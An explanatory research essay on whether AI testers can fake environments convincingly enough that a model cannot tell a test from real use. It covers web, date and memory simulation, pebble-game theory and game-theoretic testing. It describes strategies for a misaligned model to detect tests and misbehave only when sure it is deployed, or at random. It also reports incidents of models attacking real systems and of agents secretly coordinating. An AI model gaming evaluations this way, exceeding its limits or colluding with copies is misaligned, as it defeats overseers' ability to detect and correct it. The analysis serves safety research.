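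Malware may check whether it is running on a simulated computer. An agent with tools can investigate its surroundings in the same way, but it can also consider what the scene means and ask, "are my actions real?" Aonzo and colleagues point out that the answer is a single bit of information and that neural networks are good at combining many sources of evidence. Ten independent clues, each twice as likely in a test as in real use, multiply the odds of a test by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If a model takes part in 1,000 real episodes for every test, such clues would bring the odds to about even. A sandbox that calculates everything correctly can still give the test away if it doesn't look like a computer that people use for work.

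The comparison is limited because malware authors build evasion into their programs deliberately, while developers generally don't want their AI models to evade tests. But a model could still learn to do so in training. Aonzo and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave badly only when they saw a trigger, such as a particular year in the prompt. The behaviour survived standard safety training. The researchers had trained the models to behave this way on purpose, so the experiments show that such behaviour is possible but not that it arises by itself.

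Companies now run so much of their ordinary software on virtual machines that malware can no longer treat one as a clear sign that it is being analyzed. Many coding agents also work in sandboxes in real use, which helps testers because a sandbox alone is only weak evidence of a test.

Aonzo and colleagues recommend running the same task in several versions of the test environment and reporting the worst result. A model that behaves well in one version and badly in another may have been responding to the environment. They also recommend giving agents interfaces like those of real systems while blocking irreversible actions. Blocking protects the outside world, but if the model looks for the effects of a blocked action, the tester has to fake them.

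*Faking Only What an AI Model Observes* suggests treating attempts to investigate the test environment as a warning sign and limiting what agents can find out. The warning sign is difficult to apply to agents that do technical work, because a careful engineer also examines a computer before changing anything on it. If the tester restricts the model more tightly than its future users will, the test becomes less like real use.

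### Which tools can a tester supply?

The reply to the faking-burden argument works best for tools that give the model no information from outside the test, have no effects outside it, and need no more computation than the tester can supply.

| What the model can do | What the tester must supply | Does the reply hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Open invented files one at a time | The files it opens | Yes |
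| Run programs on a modest computer | A real sandbox | Yes |
| Use ordinary business software | The real software with invented data | Yes, if the data is consistent |
| Search a whole invented archive with its own programs | The full archive, or answers planned in advance | Only for small or carefully planned archives |
| Write to colleagues | Replies from a model of similar ability | Yes, if the replies stay convincing |
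| Place small orders in a market | Recorded prices | Yes |
| Move a market with large orders | The reactions of many traders | Not if the model predicts traders better than the tester does |
| Run very large calculations | The calculations themselves | Only within the tester's budget |

Access to the open web is not closed, because other people write most of what the model finds there. A tester can remove the web or any other tool that is too hard to fake, but the test then misses whatever the model could do with that tool if the company later provides it. This gap is serious for very large calculations, because a model that needs them may be helping to build the next AI system, one of the jobs in which it could do the most harm.

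## What happens when the model can look things up?

A model can fetch documents or web pages from outside its prompt during a task, which is called retrieval, but it still reads only a small part of the web. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) had eight AI models research forecasting questions using the web and an archive of about 20 million news pages. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used its tools the most, averaging 24 searches and 9 page reads per question. Each search returned ten short excerpts by default, so the model saw a few hundred excerpts per question at most.

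Retrieval does change who writes what the model observes. When a model opens emails in an invented archive, the testers' program generates every response. On the web, other people wrote the pages, which quote and link to each other, and the model may have read many of them in training. A fake page therefore has to agree with the state record, with real pages the testers don't control, and with what the model already knows.

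The choice of search results can also reveal later events. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a search for "October 7", limited to pages from before 2022, brings up articles about conflict in the Middle East. A similar search for "June 18" mostly brings up ordinary pages about the date. The articles are old, but their high ranking reflects the war that began on 7 October 2023.

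### Four ways to supply the documents

| Arrangement | What the tester must keep consistent | What can give it away |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of documents | The documents with each other and with what the model knows | An obvious document is missing |
| A frozen archive of the web | Every other sign of the date with the archive's last day | Many links fail, and nothing newer exists |
| The live web with some pages altered or removed | The altered pages with all the real pages on the same subject | The tester missed a page, or the gaps form a pattern |
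| A wholly generated web | All the generated pages with each other | Pages conflict, or well-known sites are missing |

A fixed set of documents is the easiest to control, and many real jobs come with one, such as a lawyer's case file. But the model can research only what the test's creators chose to collect, a weakness that Wang, Wang and Deng note in forecasting tests. A tester using invented documents can write a missing one when the model looks for it.

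An archive of real pages needs little work to make it consistent, because it covers real events. Wang, Wang and Deng combined news pages captured between September 2025 and 1 July 2026 with 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood at the end of that period. The models had to forecast later events, so no page in the archive could reveal the outcomes. The same search also returned the same results every time, which makes a test repeatable.

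But archives have gaps. *TimeWarp* (2026), which tests web agents on historical versions of websites, notes that the Wayback Machine, a public collection of old web pages, holds a limited number of saved states. An agent that tries to reach any other state gets an error. An archive also becomes useless for this purpose once models learn in training about events after its last day. Even a recent archive can look odd to a model that has learned its own name. One of Wang, Wang and Deng's example questions was whether GPT-6 would be released by 30 September 2026, and two of the models they tested were versions of GPT-6.

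Using the live web takes almost no effort if the tester leaves it unaltered and invents only things that wouldn't appear there, such as a dispute inside a small company. This works as long as the scenario doesn't require any public fact to be false. The tester must also stop the model from affecting real people.

Hiding public facts takes more work, and a search engine's date filter is not enough. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes and limited Google's results to pages from before each question opened (*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*). Of the 38,879 pages they retrieved, 33% contained information from after that date. At least one page gave strong evidence of the outcome for 71% of the questions, and at least one revealed it outright for 41%. For DuckDuckGo, these last two figures were 81% and 55%.

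Site owners often update old pages, and sidebars show new headlines next to old articles. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A model can also learn from what a page leaves out. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a model could infer that none had broken out by 2024.

A language model can screen pages more carefully. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, built a filter that removes anything that dates from after the chosen day or reveals the answer. On 61 past questions, it lowered five models' scores by 25 to 37 points out of 100, because they could no longer look up the outcome. Wang, Wang and Deng's screening model withheld 16% of the 302,561 pages it reviewed when models searched only the web.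 Screening for all their experiments cost about $1,200. A second review of 3,087 pages, with more reasoning, found later information in 14 that had passed. That is about one in 220, so a model that reads hundreds of pages will probably come across such a page.

Removing pages leaves gaps. In a sample of 700 forecasts from Wang, Wang and Deng, about a third of the places for web results were empty, compared with 9% of those for archive documents. Chai and colleagues' filter is given the correct answer, and it once withheld a legitimate prediction of an award nomination because the prediction proved right. A model that detected a pattern in the missing predictions might therefore infer the answer.

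A wholly generated web avoids conflicts with real pages, but the tester has to supply everything. *SearchGym* (2026) used a language model to write a web for training search agents. The researchers started from a knowledge graph, which lists things and the relations between them. For each item, the language model wrote a page in a randomly chosen layout, based on the item's attributes and its relations to neighbouring items. The pages all draw their facts from this one graph, just as the distances on the invented map in an earlier section came from one set of coordinates.

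The writing can still introduce mistakes. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) gives the example of a product that costs $49 in a shop's list and $59 on its own page. The paper describes using a program that records each item's attributes in a database and flags any page that doesn't match. It also describes checks for leftover placeholder text, negative prices and birth dates in the future.

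The tester can leave out anything that the model's browsing tool removes. *EcoGEO* (2026) used an invented product, with news, reviews and official pages about it written as lightly formatted text. It didn't need complete web pages because its agent's tool reduces every page to the same kind of text. A model that works from screenshots would need the full pages.

A generated web works much better for an invented product than for the whole world. Models know many real sites from training, and the simulators in the Qwen Team's benchmark scored poorly at predicting real search results.

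### Hiding today's date

In *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?*, Kovařík and Gavenčiak use the date to show how closely facts depend on each other. Testers can usually let a model know the real date, but not always. For example, someone who has already submitted a grant proposal might test whether a model would have sabotaged it. A model that knew the real date could notice that the deadline has passed.

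The date is also an example of the public facts that a test might have to falsify. Kovařík and Gavenčiak imagine an AI that will try to take over only if a crisis makes a great power desperate for its help. To test this AI with a fake war, a tester would have to change share prices, flight routes and event listings as well as the news.

Suppose today is 5 December 2026. A tester can convince a model that the date is 28 November mainly by hiding a week of real information, but to convince it that the date is 12 December, the tester has to invent information about a week that hasn't happened yet.

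If a test is set a week in the future, on 12 December, a program can easily replace the date wherever it appears, but the news will still be a week old. The tester has to write new stories, and every site that would cover an invented event has to report it consistently. The model doesn't know the future, so an invented football score only has to be plausible and the same everywhere. Scheduled matches and elections still have to take place on time in the invented news.

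Invented share prices also have to match across sites, and a market index has to agree with the prices of the shares in it. The tester can calculate all of these from one table. Going back a week creates a different problem, because some price pages are continually updated. Chai and colleagues cite Yahoo Finance's historical prices page, whose address and date in the search engine stay the same while its table grows.

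Moving the date by six months affects the season far more than moving it by a week. A model is unlikely to believe it is summer if online shops are selling Christmas products. The tester could have another AI edit the shops' pages, but that AI would also have to keep them consistent with weather reports, school holidays and everything else that depends on the season.

A fake new software version needs release notes, a history of changes and, if the model can download it, code that runs. To set the test a week in the past, the tester can just offer the previous version.

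Signed records are the hardest to fake. A digital signature is a number calculated from a message with a secret key. Anyone can check the number with a matching public key, but producing it without the secret key is infeasible. Kovařík and Gavenčiak mention certificate transparency logs, which are public lists of websites' security certificates, and the timestamps in blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. Blockchains also use other cryptographic methods to make past entries hard to rewrite.

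These records make some false dates harder to maintain than others. A genuine record from 5 December rules out 28 November as today's date, but not 12 December. A tester who claims a later date than the real one doesn't have to forge or explain away any existing record, but does have to explain why there are no newer ones. The tester can block access to the sites that would have them, but the deception then depends on how suspicious the outage looks to the model.

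The model may also learn the date without using the web. Wang, Wang and Deng asked every model to forecast as if it were 1 July, but OpenAI's models ran inside a coding tool that showed them the real date. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put an agent in a sandbox with almost no access to outside networks and asked it to learn what it could about its situation. The agent identified the institute and pieced together a timeline of its research. A fake clock can also reveal that a test is a test, as it did in the simulated company that Taraz and colleagues built.

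### The Sandbox of Future Internet

Kovařík and Gavenčiak have proposed an experiment based on the date example. In *Open Problems*, they call it the Sandbox of Future Internet. An AI agent makes a series of web requests. In deployment, the requests go to live websites. In the test, a program with access to the real internet intercepts the requests and tries to convince the agent that it is a week later than it really is.

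The experiment has four levels of scope:

1. One project on the software-sharing site GitHub, including its history of changes, reported problems and automatic test results.
2. A list of approved websites, which have to agree with each other.
3. A company's internal systems, including its ongoing projects and the relationships between its staff.
4. The full internet, including news, markets, blockchains, social media and software versions.

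It also has four kinds of checker:

- an AI that is working on something else and may happen to notice an inconsistency
- an AI that has to judge, after finishing its task, whether what it saw was real
- an AI that actively looks for inconsistencies
- checks that people prepare by hand, for example using blockchains or material they have arranged to publish on a particular day.

The baselines are four simple ways to fake the web. The sandbox could serve the current internet unchanged, have a language model edit it to look as it might a week later, make the same edits but return "page not found" for sites that are hard to fake, or have a language model write everything. Kovařík and Gavenčiak predict that company systems and the full internet will be far harder to fake than one project or a few approved sites.

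Testing with the unchanged internet would show how often an agent misses a false date when nobody tries to hide the real one. Comparing the edited web with the version that returns errors would show whether models find a missing site less suspicious than a badly faked one. Because the gap is one week, the experimenters could also wait that long, record the real web and see how often a judge mistook the fake for it.

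Kovařík and Gavenčiak say they have designed the experiment but not yet built it, and nobody appears to have published a run. The forecasting studies are the nearest equivalent, although they move the date back instead of forward. They suggest that hiding later information is feasible and takes few resources. Wang, Wang and Deng score accuracy on a scale where always forecasting 50% earns 50 and perfect forecasts earn 100. On the questions that every model answered, models averaged 0.9 points higher with the screened web than with the archive. Leaks probably explain no more than that small difference, some of which may come from useful older pages that the archive lacked. Chai and colleagues found that scores on their filtered web correlated strongly with scores on live questions.

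These studies measure how much information from after the chosen date still reaches the model, but they don't show whether a model would believe a false date. Wang, Wang and Deng told the models when the archive ended and asked them to forecast from that day. A model could follow these instructions while knowing the date was false. The studies also don't show whether a tester could invent a convincing week of the future, which the Sandbox of Future Internet would test.

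### When a search turns up the test

A model that searches the web may find the test it is taking. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with six sets of medical questions, mainly using the research agent Tongyi Deep Research. The researchers checked whether the agent's searches returned sites known to host test material, how closely the pages it opened matched the questions, and whether those pages contained the answers.

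Wang, Zhang and colleagues found test material in the searches for all six sets, but the amount varied widely. In MedMCQA, an older and widely copied set, the agent opened a page containing the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions. In MedXpertQA, it did so for only 23 of 2,450. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from MedQA, another older set. The researchers estimate that finding test material raised scores by up to 4%.

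These matches show that the agents reached test material, but not that they recognised a test. An agent that finds an answer on an exam revision site may treat it as ordinary research. A published description of a safety test would reveal more, because the model could learn from it what the testers were looking for. Making the scenario more consistent wouldn't prevent this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend isolated sandboxes, private or newly generated questions, and records of everything the agent searches for and opens.

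### When a model takes the real web for a fake

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the opposite mistake. Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which a model broke into real organisations' systems, and later found a fourth. In one of the four, Claude Mythos 5 decided that the environment was staged, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

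In a later assessment, Anthropic reports that an internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was using a full replica. The model eventually corrected this mistake and stopped its attack, but it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points.

Under the faking-burden argument, a capable model should have rejected the idea that it was in a replica, because no tester would pay to copy the entire internet. At least one capable model did not reason this way, or did so only late in the episode. But this is weak evidence against the argument, because the model's instructions had told it that everything was simulated. Anthropic also concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing their tasks. When fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw its tool results one at a time, they were much more likely to recognise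 signs of a real system. A model looking for real opportunities to misbehave might judge the same evidence more accurately.

### What testers can do, and what it costs

A company can make blocked pages in a test less revealing by also blocking pages in real use. If tests block 16% of pages and deployment blocks 2%, each blocked page multiplies the odds of a test by eight. If both block the same kinds of page at the same rate, a blocked page is no evidence of a test. Kovařík and Gavenčiak suggest refusing some requests at random and always blocking sites that would give a test away. They note that the block has to cover every source of the same information, since blocking one copy of a paper doesn't help if the model can find another. This makes the model less useful to users. At a 16% rate, it would fail to open about one page in six, including some it needed.

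The company could also give the model an archive in both tests and deployment. If it updated the archive every day, the tests could use the same pages as real work. In Wang, Wang and Deng's experiment, the archive alone gave models about four-fifths of the improvement they got from the archive and web together. The gap was larger in technology, health and culture, where the news archive may have lacked important pages from companies and regulators. In those fields, the archive raised average scores by 1.7 to 3.5 points, while both sources together raised them by 4.0 to 6.3. These forecasts started on the archive's last day, so a user with an older archive would probably lose more. A model limited to an archive also couldn't book a flight or check whether a shop had an item in stock.

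Testers can avoid most of these problems by choosing tasks that need no current facts, such as repairing code or auditing old accounts. A deployed model may not need the web for such work, so the lack of web access doesn't suggest a test. But these tests cover fewer of the situations in which a model could do harm. For example, they can't show how a model would behave while spying on a foreign government, because that work depends on current information.

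## What happens when the model remembers?

A model that keeps notes can look up its own past as well as the web. This gives the tester more to fake, and it also changes which lies the model can catch. An observer who sees very little at a time but remembers some of it can catch a lie that an observer with a much wider view would miss, as a small puzzle shows.

### Five houses in a ring

Five houses stand in a ring, so each has two neighbours. Someone claims that every house is red or blue and that no two neighbours have the same colour. This is impossible because the colours would have to alternate around the ring, and with an odd number of houses, the last would be the same colour as the first, which is next to it.

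An observer who looks at any four houses at once finds nothing wrong, because leaving out one house turns the ring into a row, and the colours of four houses in a row can alternate. If the observer forgets those four and looks at a different four, the liar can show new colours that also alternate.

Now suppose the observer asks about one house at a time and the liar makes up each answer on the spot. The observer can remember only a fixed number of colours, including the newest, and has to forget one to make room for another. The liar knows which colours the observer still remembers, and can give a forgotten house a different colour the next time the observer asks about it.

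An observer who can remember only two colours at a time never catches the liar, however many times they go round the ring. When the observer asks about a new house, they remember the colour of at most one other. If the two houses are neighbours, the liar names the opposite colour to the remembered one. If they aren't, the liar can name either colour.

An observer with room for three colours needs only one lap:

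1. The observer asks about house 1, and the liar says red.
2. House 2 has to be blue, because the observer remembers house 1.
3. House 3 has to be red, because the observer remembers house 2. The observer now forgets house 2 but keeps house 1.
4. House 4 has to be blue, because the observer remembers house 3. The observer now forgets house 3.
5. House 5 stands between house 4, which is blue, and house 1, which is red. Neither answer works.

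The same moves work on a ring of 1,001 houses. An observer who sees 1,000 of them at once but forgets everything between looks never catches the liar, while one who sees a single house at a time but remembers two colours from one question to the next catches the liar within 1,001 questions.

If the houses had real paint, remembering two colours at a time would be enough to catch the liar. The observer could compare each house with the one before, and would find two matching neighbours by the time they got back to house 1. The liar can avoid this only by changing colours that the observer has forgotten. So if the observer forgets enough, a world made on demand can convincingly imitate one that couldn't exist.

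### How much memory does it take to catch a lie?

Logicians call contests like this pebble games. Abramsky and Shah (2020), in *Relating Structure and Power*, describe a game in which a player called Spoiler tries to show that two structures differ, while Duplicator tries to make them look the same. Each player marks places with a fixed number of pebbles, and once all the pebbles are in use, Spoiler has to move an old one to mark a new place. The pebbles act as a sliding window whose size limits what Spoiler can find out, though the game can go on for any number of moves. In the ring, the pebbles are the colours the observer remembers.

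The number of answers an observer must remember to expose a lie depends on the lie. *On the dynamic width of the 3-colorability problem* (Atserias, Dawar and Verbitsky, 2013) studies the colouring game with three colours on any arrangement of neighbours. Remembering three answers is always enough to expose an impossible claim with two colours, but no fixed number is enough for every arrangement with three. In the hardest arrangements, the number needed grows in proportion to the number of houses, although it never exceeds three quarters of the number of houses plus one. If the arrangement can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, it grows only with the square root of the number of houses.

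The mathematician Pavel Pudlák used a similar game in *Proofs as Games*, and Nordström and de Rezende (2023) retell it as a trial in *Lecture 20*. The defendant claims to have fitted *n* + 1 pigeons into *n* pigeonholes, one to a hole. The prosecutor asks questions such as "does pigeon 3 fly into hole 8?", writes the answers in a record and may erase some of them. The defendant can see the record and can change any answer the prosecutor has erased. To win, the prosecutor has to show the jury a contradictory record, in which two pigeons share a hole or a pigeon has none.

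The defendant can hold out for a long time by following a plan:

- Before the trial, give a random *n*/4 of the pigeons their own holes and never change them.
- For any other pigeon, keep answering "no", and settle on a hole only once the record rules out half of the holes for it.
- If the prosecutor later erases enough of those answers, give up that hole again.

Nordström and de Rezende show that the prosecutor can't win against this plan unless the record holds detailed notes on *n*/4 pigeons at once. With 1,000 holes, that means at least 250 notes. A tester could similarly fix a few important facts in advance, settle others only when the model has learned enough to make them necessary, and drop them when no trace remains.

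The memory a questioner needs is also related to how the contradiction can be proved. In one standard system of proof, each line is a claim that at least one of several simple facts holds, and the width of the proof is the number of facts in its longest line. *The complexity of proving that a graph is Ramsey* (2013) states that a questioner can always win if they can remember one more answer than the width of the narrowest proof. The ring has a proof with at most two facts per line, so remembering three answers is enough to catch the liar.

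Some mistakes in a test resemble the ring. Suppose one email implies that an invoice came before a delivery, another that the delivery came before an audit, and a third that the audit came before the invoice. A model that reads them in that order can notice the contradiction by remembering only that the invoice came before the latest event. Other mistakes resemble the pigeons. For example, a test might imply that a firm has given each of its 1,001 employees a private office in a building with 1,000 offices. To notice this, a model would need to remember many facts at once, unless it could save them in a file and have a program count them.

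### How long must the state record last?

The liar's answers only have to agree with the colours that the observer still remembers. Similarly, a tester's state record has to include a detail only while the model, or something the model can consult, retains a trace of it. Dropping a detail saves almost no storage, but it gives the tester back some freedom. In the fraud case from an earlier section, the answer that Carla received no copy led to a dead end because it conflicted with three earlier statements taken together. If the model has lost every trace of even one of them, the tester can safely give that answer.

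| What the model carries over | How long a detail stays in the state record | Does rewinding work? |
|---|---|---|
| The full text of one long episode | Until the episode ends | Yes, by deleting the text from the flaw onwards |
| A summary that replaces older text | Until the detail and everything inferred from it have gone | Yes, if the tester also restores the earlier summary |
| Notes kept between episodes | As long as any note depends on it | Only if the tester can restore the notes and redo the later episodes |
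| Notes shared between copies | As long as any copy can read such a note | Only if the tester can restore all the copies together |

**A long context window** requires the tester to keep everything in it consistent, but it is also the easiest kind of memory to rewind, because all of it is in one text that the tester controls.

In long tasks, the program that runs an agent often has the model summarise older text when the context window fills up, and then deletes the original. The tester still has to keep track of details that the summary leaves out. If the summary records only that the March payments add up, every March payment the tester invents afterwards must be consistent with that. If the model has put a contradiction in the summary, the tester has to restore both the text and the summary from before the mistake, because deleting the email that caused the contradiction doesn't remove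 it from the summary.

A tester also knows less than the liar in the ring. The liar knows exactly what the observer remembers, and each memory is a single colour. A tester can read the summary, but may not foresee everything the model will infer from it.

**Notes kept between episodes** let a model collect evidence slowly. If the observer with room for two colours also had a slip of paper with space for one more, the liar would lose. Suppose, as in an earlier section, that 1% of a simulator's responses contain a flaw and that the model needs to see three flaws before it concludes that it is in a test. A model that starts afresh each time will rarely see that many in an episode of 50 responses. If it writes down every flaw, it will have a list of about 20 after 40 such episodes, and the chance that the list has fewer than three is below one in a million. (Real work produces oddities too, so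 a model that keeps count for months should require more than three. But it can also compare how often they occur.)

Persistent memory makes a flaw especially laborious to fix when the model notices it late. If the model notices in its fortieth episode that something in the third was wrong, the tester has to restore the notes as they stood in the third episode and run 38 episodes again. Rewinding fails completely if a trace survives somewhere the tester can't restore, such as an online account.

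**Copies that share notes** can compare the answers they received separately. If 100 copies each receive 50 responses and share nothing, the tester only has to avoid contradictions within each set of 50, which is 122,500 pairs of responses in total. If the copies share everything, all 5,000 responses have to be consistent with one another, which is about 12.5 million pairs. The tester then needs either one state record for all the copies or a generator that gives the same answer to the same question without a record. *Entanglement*, an essay from Kovařík and Gavenčiak's project, lists jobs that might give a powerful AI a real chance to increase its influence. One of them is a personal assistant that serves many people at once and can coordinate between its copies.

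A tester may also be wrong about which copies can communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated with each other. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) reproduced parts of that incident in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*. One model occasionally warned other agents that its surroundings seemed simulated, and the researchers point out that such warnings could build up a shared memory. Rewinding the copy that wrote a warning does not erase the warning from copies that have already read it.

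### Making an AI forget its tests

Forgetting helps the tester by hiding mistakes. It can also keep an AI from knowing how many tests it has already taken and whether the current episode is another one. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) use game theory to work out what a company could gain from this.

In their model, a company is deciding whether to deploy an AI that may be aligned with the company's wishes or misaligned. The task offers two actions, one good and one bad. The company first runs *N* tests that look exactly like the real task, and the AI forgets each one before the next episode. The payoffs depend only on what happens in deployment:

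| Outcome | Company's payoff | Misaligned AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The company doesn't deploy the AI | 0 | 0 |
| The AI takes the good action in deployment | *G* | −1 |
| The AI takes the bad action in deployment | −1 | *R* |

*G* and *R* are positive numbers. An aligned AI has the same payoffs as the company, so it always takes the good action. A misaligned AI that could recognise the tests would behave well in all of them and badly in deployment, and the company would learn nothing.

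An AI that can neither recognise a test nor remember earlier episodes has no basis for acting differently in one episode than in another. It can only choose a probability *p* of taking the good action, and that probability applies to every episode, including the real one. If the company deploys only an AI that behaves well in all *N* tests, the misaligned AI's expected payoff is:

*p*ᴺ × [(1 − *p*) × *R* − *p*]

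The first part is its chance of passing every test, and the part in square brackets is what it can expect once it is in use. If it always takes the bad action, the company never deploys it. If it always takes the good action, it passes but then does the opposite of what it wants. Its best choice is in between:

*p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1)

*p* stays below *R*/(*R* + 1) however many tests there are, because above that level the AI would be better off if the company never deployed it. If *R* is 9, for example, the AI takes the bad action more than 10% of the time. With enough tests, the company will almost certainly catch it, because its chance of passing them all falls from 13% with 10 tests to 0.2% with 50 and about one in 100,000 with 100.

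Catching misaligned AIs is the company's best option if *R* is at most 1/*G*. When *R* is 9, this condition holds if a bad action does at least nine times as much harm as a good action does good. If the harm is smaller, the company can profit from deploying a misaligned AI that behaves well often enough. The company can then announce a pass mark slightly below *R*/(*R* + 1). The AI does best by behaving just well enough to pass, and since it can't tell when the tests are over, it behaves equally well in deployment.

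### Promises and memory

The pass mark works only if the company can commit to it in advance. Once an AI behaves well enough to be worth deploying even if it is misaligned, the company will want to deploy it whatever the test results are. If the AI foresees this, it has no reason to behave well. Chen and colleagues prove that a company that can't commit never does better than it would by identifying the aligned AIs and deploying only those, though with enough tests it can get arbitrarily close to that result.

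If the company picks the number of tests at random, an AI that remembers its tests can still be unsure whether the next episode is real. Suppose the company draws a number from 0 to 99, runs that many tests and deploys the AI if it has behaved well in all of them. When *R* is at most 1/*G*, a misaligned AI does best by misbehaving at the first opportunity. The company catches it unless the number drawn was 0, which happens 1% of the time.

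But this requires the company to keep a difficult promise to deploy the AI untested whenever it draws 0. A company worried about misalignment will want to run a test first, and an AI that expects this will behave well in that test. Chen and colleagues show that if the AI remembers and the company can't commit, tests are worthless, and the company may as well decide from its initial estimate of the risk.

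| | The company can commit to a plan | The company can't commit |
|---|---|---|
| The AI forgets its tests | The company gets its best possible result | The company can still screen out misaligned AIs |
| The AI remembers its tests | The company gets its best possible result by randomising the number of tests | Tests don't help |

The table assumes that the company can run many tests and that a misaligned AI would rather stay out of use than behave well. If it would rather be in use and behave well, the company can get it to behave well all the time in all four cases.

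### What the result assumes about memory

Chen and colleagues assume that the company can run copies with identical memories, and that tests and deployment look the same to those copies. Language models without persistent memory meet the first condition almost automatically, because they carry no record from one episode to the next. If a product keeps notes, it no longer meets that condition unless its developers restore the notes before each test. The assumption also fails if supposedly separate copies can communicate.

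The second condition presupposes a claim that proponents of the faking-burden argument dispute. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that economically valuable tasks with long-term plans may be hard to simulate. They also assume that the company can tell a good action from a bad one in every test, which is easier for a mathematical proof than for a year of management decisions.

Tests don't have to look identical to real use. The AI may receive clues about whether it is in a test, and these clues may be related across episodes. The company can still catch nearly every misaligned AI, provided that each possible clue appears in tests with at least some fixed probability. The AI then risks exposing itself whenever it acts on a clue, however suggestive the clue is.

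The company may need a very large number of tests, though. Suppose a misaligned AI misbehaves only when it sees a clue that appears in one test in 1,000, and then only 10% of the time. Each test has a one in 10,000 chance of catching it, so the company needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of catching it. If the clue never appears in tests, no number of tests will catch the AI. For an AI with persistent memory, a file of notes from months of real use could be such a clue if all the tests start with an empty file.

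Chen and colleagues also note that if AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally, it may be wrong to run them repeatedly with altered memories.

### What can testers do about a model's memory?

The simplest answer is to wipe the memory before every test. This keeps the model from remembering flaws it noticed in earlier tests and makes rewinding easy, but the test matches deployment only if the deployed model usually starts without notes. If 90% of real episodes begin with notes and no test does, an empty memory raises the odds that an episode is a test by a factor of ten.

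A company can avoid this difference by wiping the memory in deployment as well. How much this reduces the AI's usefulness depends on the task. *Entanglement* gives the example of an AI that advises a chess player. Its operators can reset it after every turn and show it only the current board. A model that manages a building project can't work this way, because it needs a record of its commitments and who they were made to. The company could delete notes after a month, which would also limit how long testers have to keep details in the state record, but the model would then lose track of commitments that last longer.

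Copying the memory preserves more of the model's usefulness. The company saves the model's notes during real use, runs each test on a separate copy and deletes the copy afterwards. A hundred tests can start from the same notes, and none will contain any trace of the others. Chen and colleagues mention a similar arrangement, in which an AI keeps its memory for a while, then pauses, and several copies continue from that state. If one copy continues in real use while the others are tested, they all start with the same past. But after another month, the deployed model has notes that no test copy had, so the company has to take a new snapshot and test again.

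These snapshots are also real memory files, which testers could hardly write convincingly from scratch. In coding tests, audits that continued a real session looked about as realistic as other real sessions, which is some evidence for this approach. The tester starts with a consistent history, but every new detail has to fit it. If the notes mention a colleague's holiday, an unpaid invoice and an argument about a deadline, the invented continuation has to agree with all three. The notes may also contain private information about users, which the company needs permission to use. An unreleased model has no notes of its own, but testers can give it notes from its predecessor, as long as the deployed model will also inherit them.

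If a test runs over many episodes, the tester needs one state record for all of them. At the $500 per long episode calculated earlier, 40 episodes would cost $20,000 if the simulator reread only the current episode before each response, and about $800,000 if it also reread all the earlier ones. A tester can avoid most of the extra cost by storing names, dates, balances and promises in a database and looking up only the relevant ones. The database also has to include what the model has inferred and written in its notes, because a later answer can contradict an inference as easily as it can contradict an email.

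## What if deployment shows the model more than any test can fake?

Even if testers solved all the problems described so far and every test looked exactly like some real episode, they would learn only how the model behaves in episodes of that kind. A model that works for months inside real companies will also meet situations that none of the tests resembled. If it can recognize those situations, it can pass every test and then misbehave in them.

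### Acting only when sure

A model that wanted to hide its goals could misbehave whenever it saw no sign of a test, but this would be risky because the testers need to catch it only once. Even if it recognised 99% of tests, it would have only about one chance in 23,000 of recognising all of 1,000 tests.

Kovařík and Gavenčiak imagine a model that misbehaves only when it is confident that an opportunity is real. *Deployment Awareness*, an earlier version of their post on the subject, supposes that the model is this confident in 1% of real episodes. The model passes every test, without recognising any of them as tests, because no test makes it confident. In a million real episodes a day, it would get 10,000 opportunities to misbehave.

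Testers can't prevent this by removing the oddities that occur only in their tests. An observation that occurs only in real use still tells the AI that it isn't being tested, until some test contains that observation too. Chen and colleagues' game included such an observation, a clue that never appeared in tests, and no number of tests could catch an AI that waited for it.

A model can't know what every test contains, but it can estimate what a test would cost. Generating scenes on demand lowers that cost, so a model with an outdated estimate might mistake a test for deployment and reveal behavior it would otherwise hide. Kovařík writes in the comments on the post that testers mostly don't build scenes this way, and that current models know it. (Petri does something similar for short tasks.) If the practice spread, he would expect models to learn about it and hold back. But he doubts this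 would help in the situations that matter most.

Knowing that a situation is real isn't enough reason for the model to misbehave either. *Deployment Awareness* points out that a strategic AI's choice depends on whether an action could backfire and how much the AI would gain. A company may monitor and retrain a deployed model, so the model also has to expect to get away with misbehaving.

Even if a model could never tell that a situation was real, it could misbehave at random. If it does so in one episode in 10,000, it has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests without misbehaving. In a million real episodes a day, it would misbehave about 100 times. Kovařík and Gavenčiak calculate that if testers ran *N* perfect tests before every real use, the odds of catching the model before it misbehaved in real use would be about *N* to 1, but no company tests that much. People would soon notice a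 hundred visible incidents a day, so random misbehaviour is mainly a danger when the harm is hard to spot, such as a subtle flaw in a 100-page business plan.

### How much does an important job reveal?

Waiting for a situation that no test can fake is only worthwhile if one will occur. Kovařík and Gavenčiak conjecture that one will, because important tasks require a lot of information. They call the least information a task requires its minimum entanglement.

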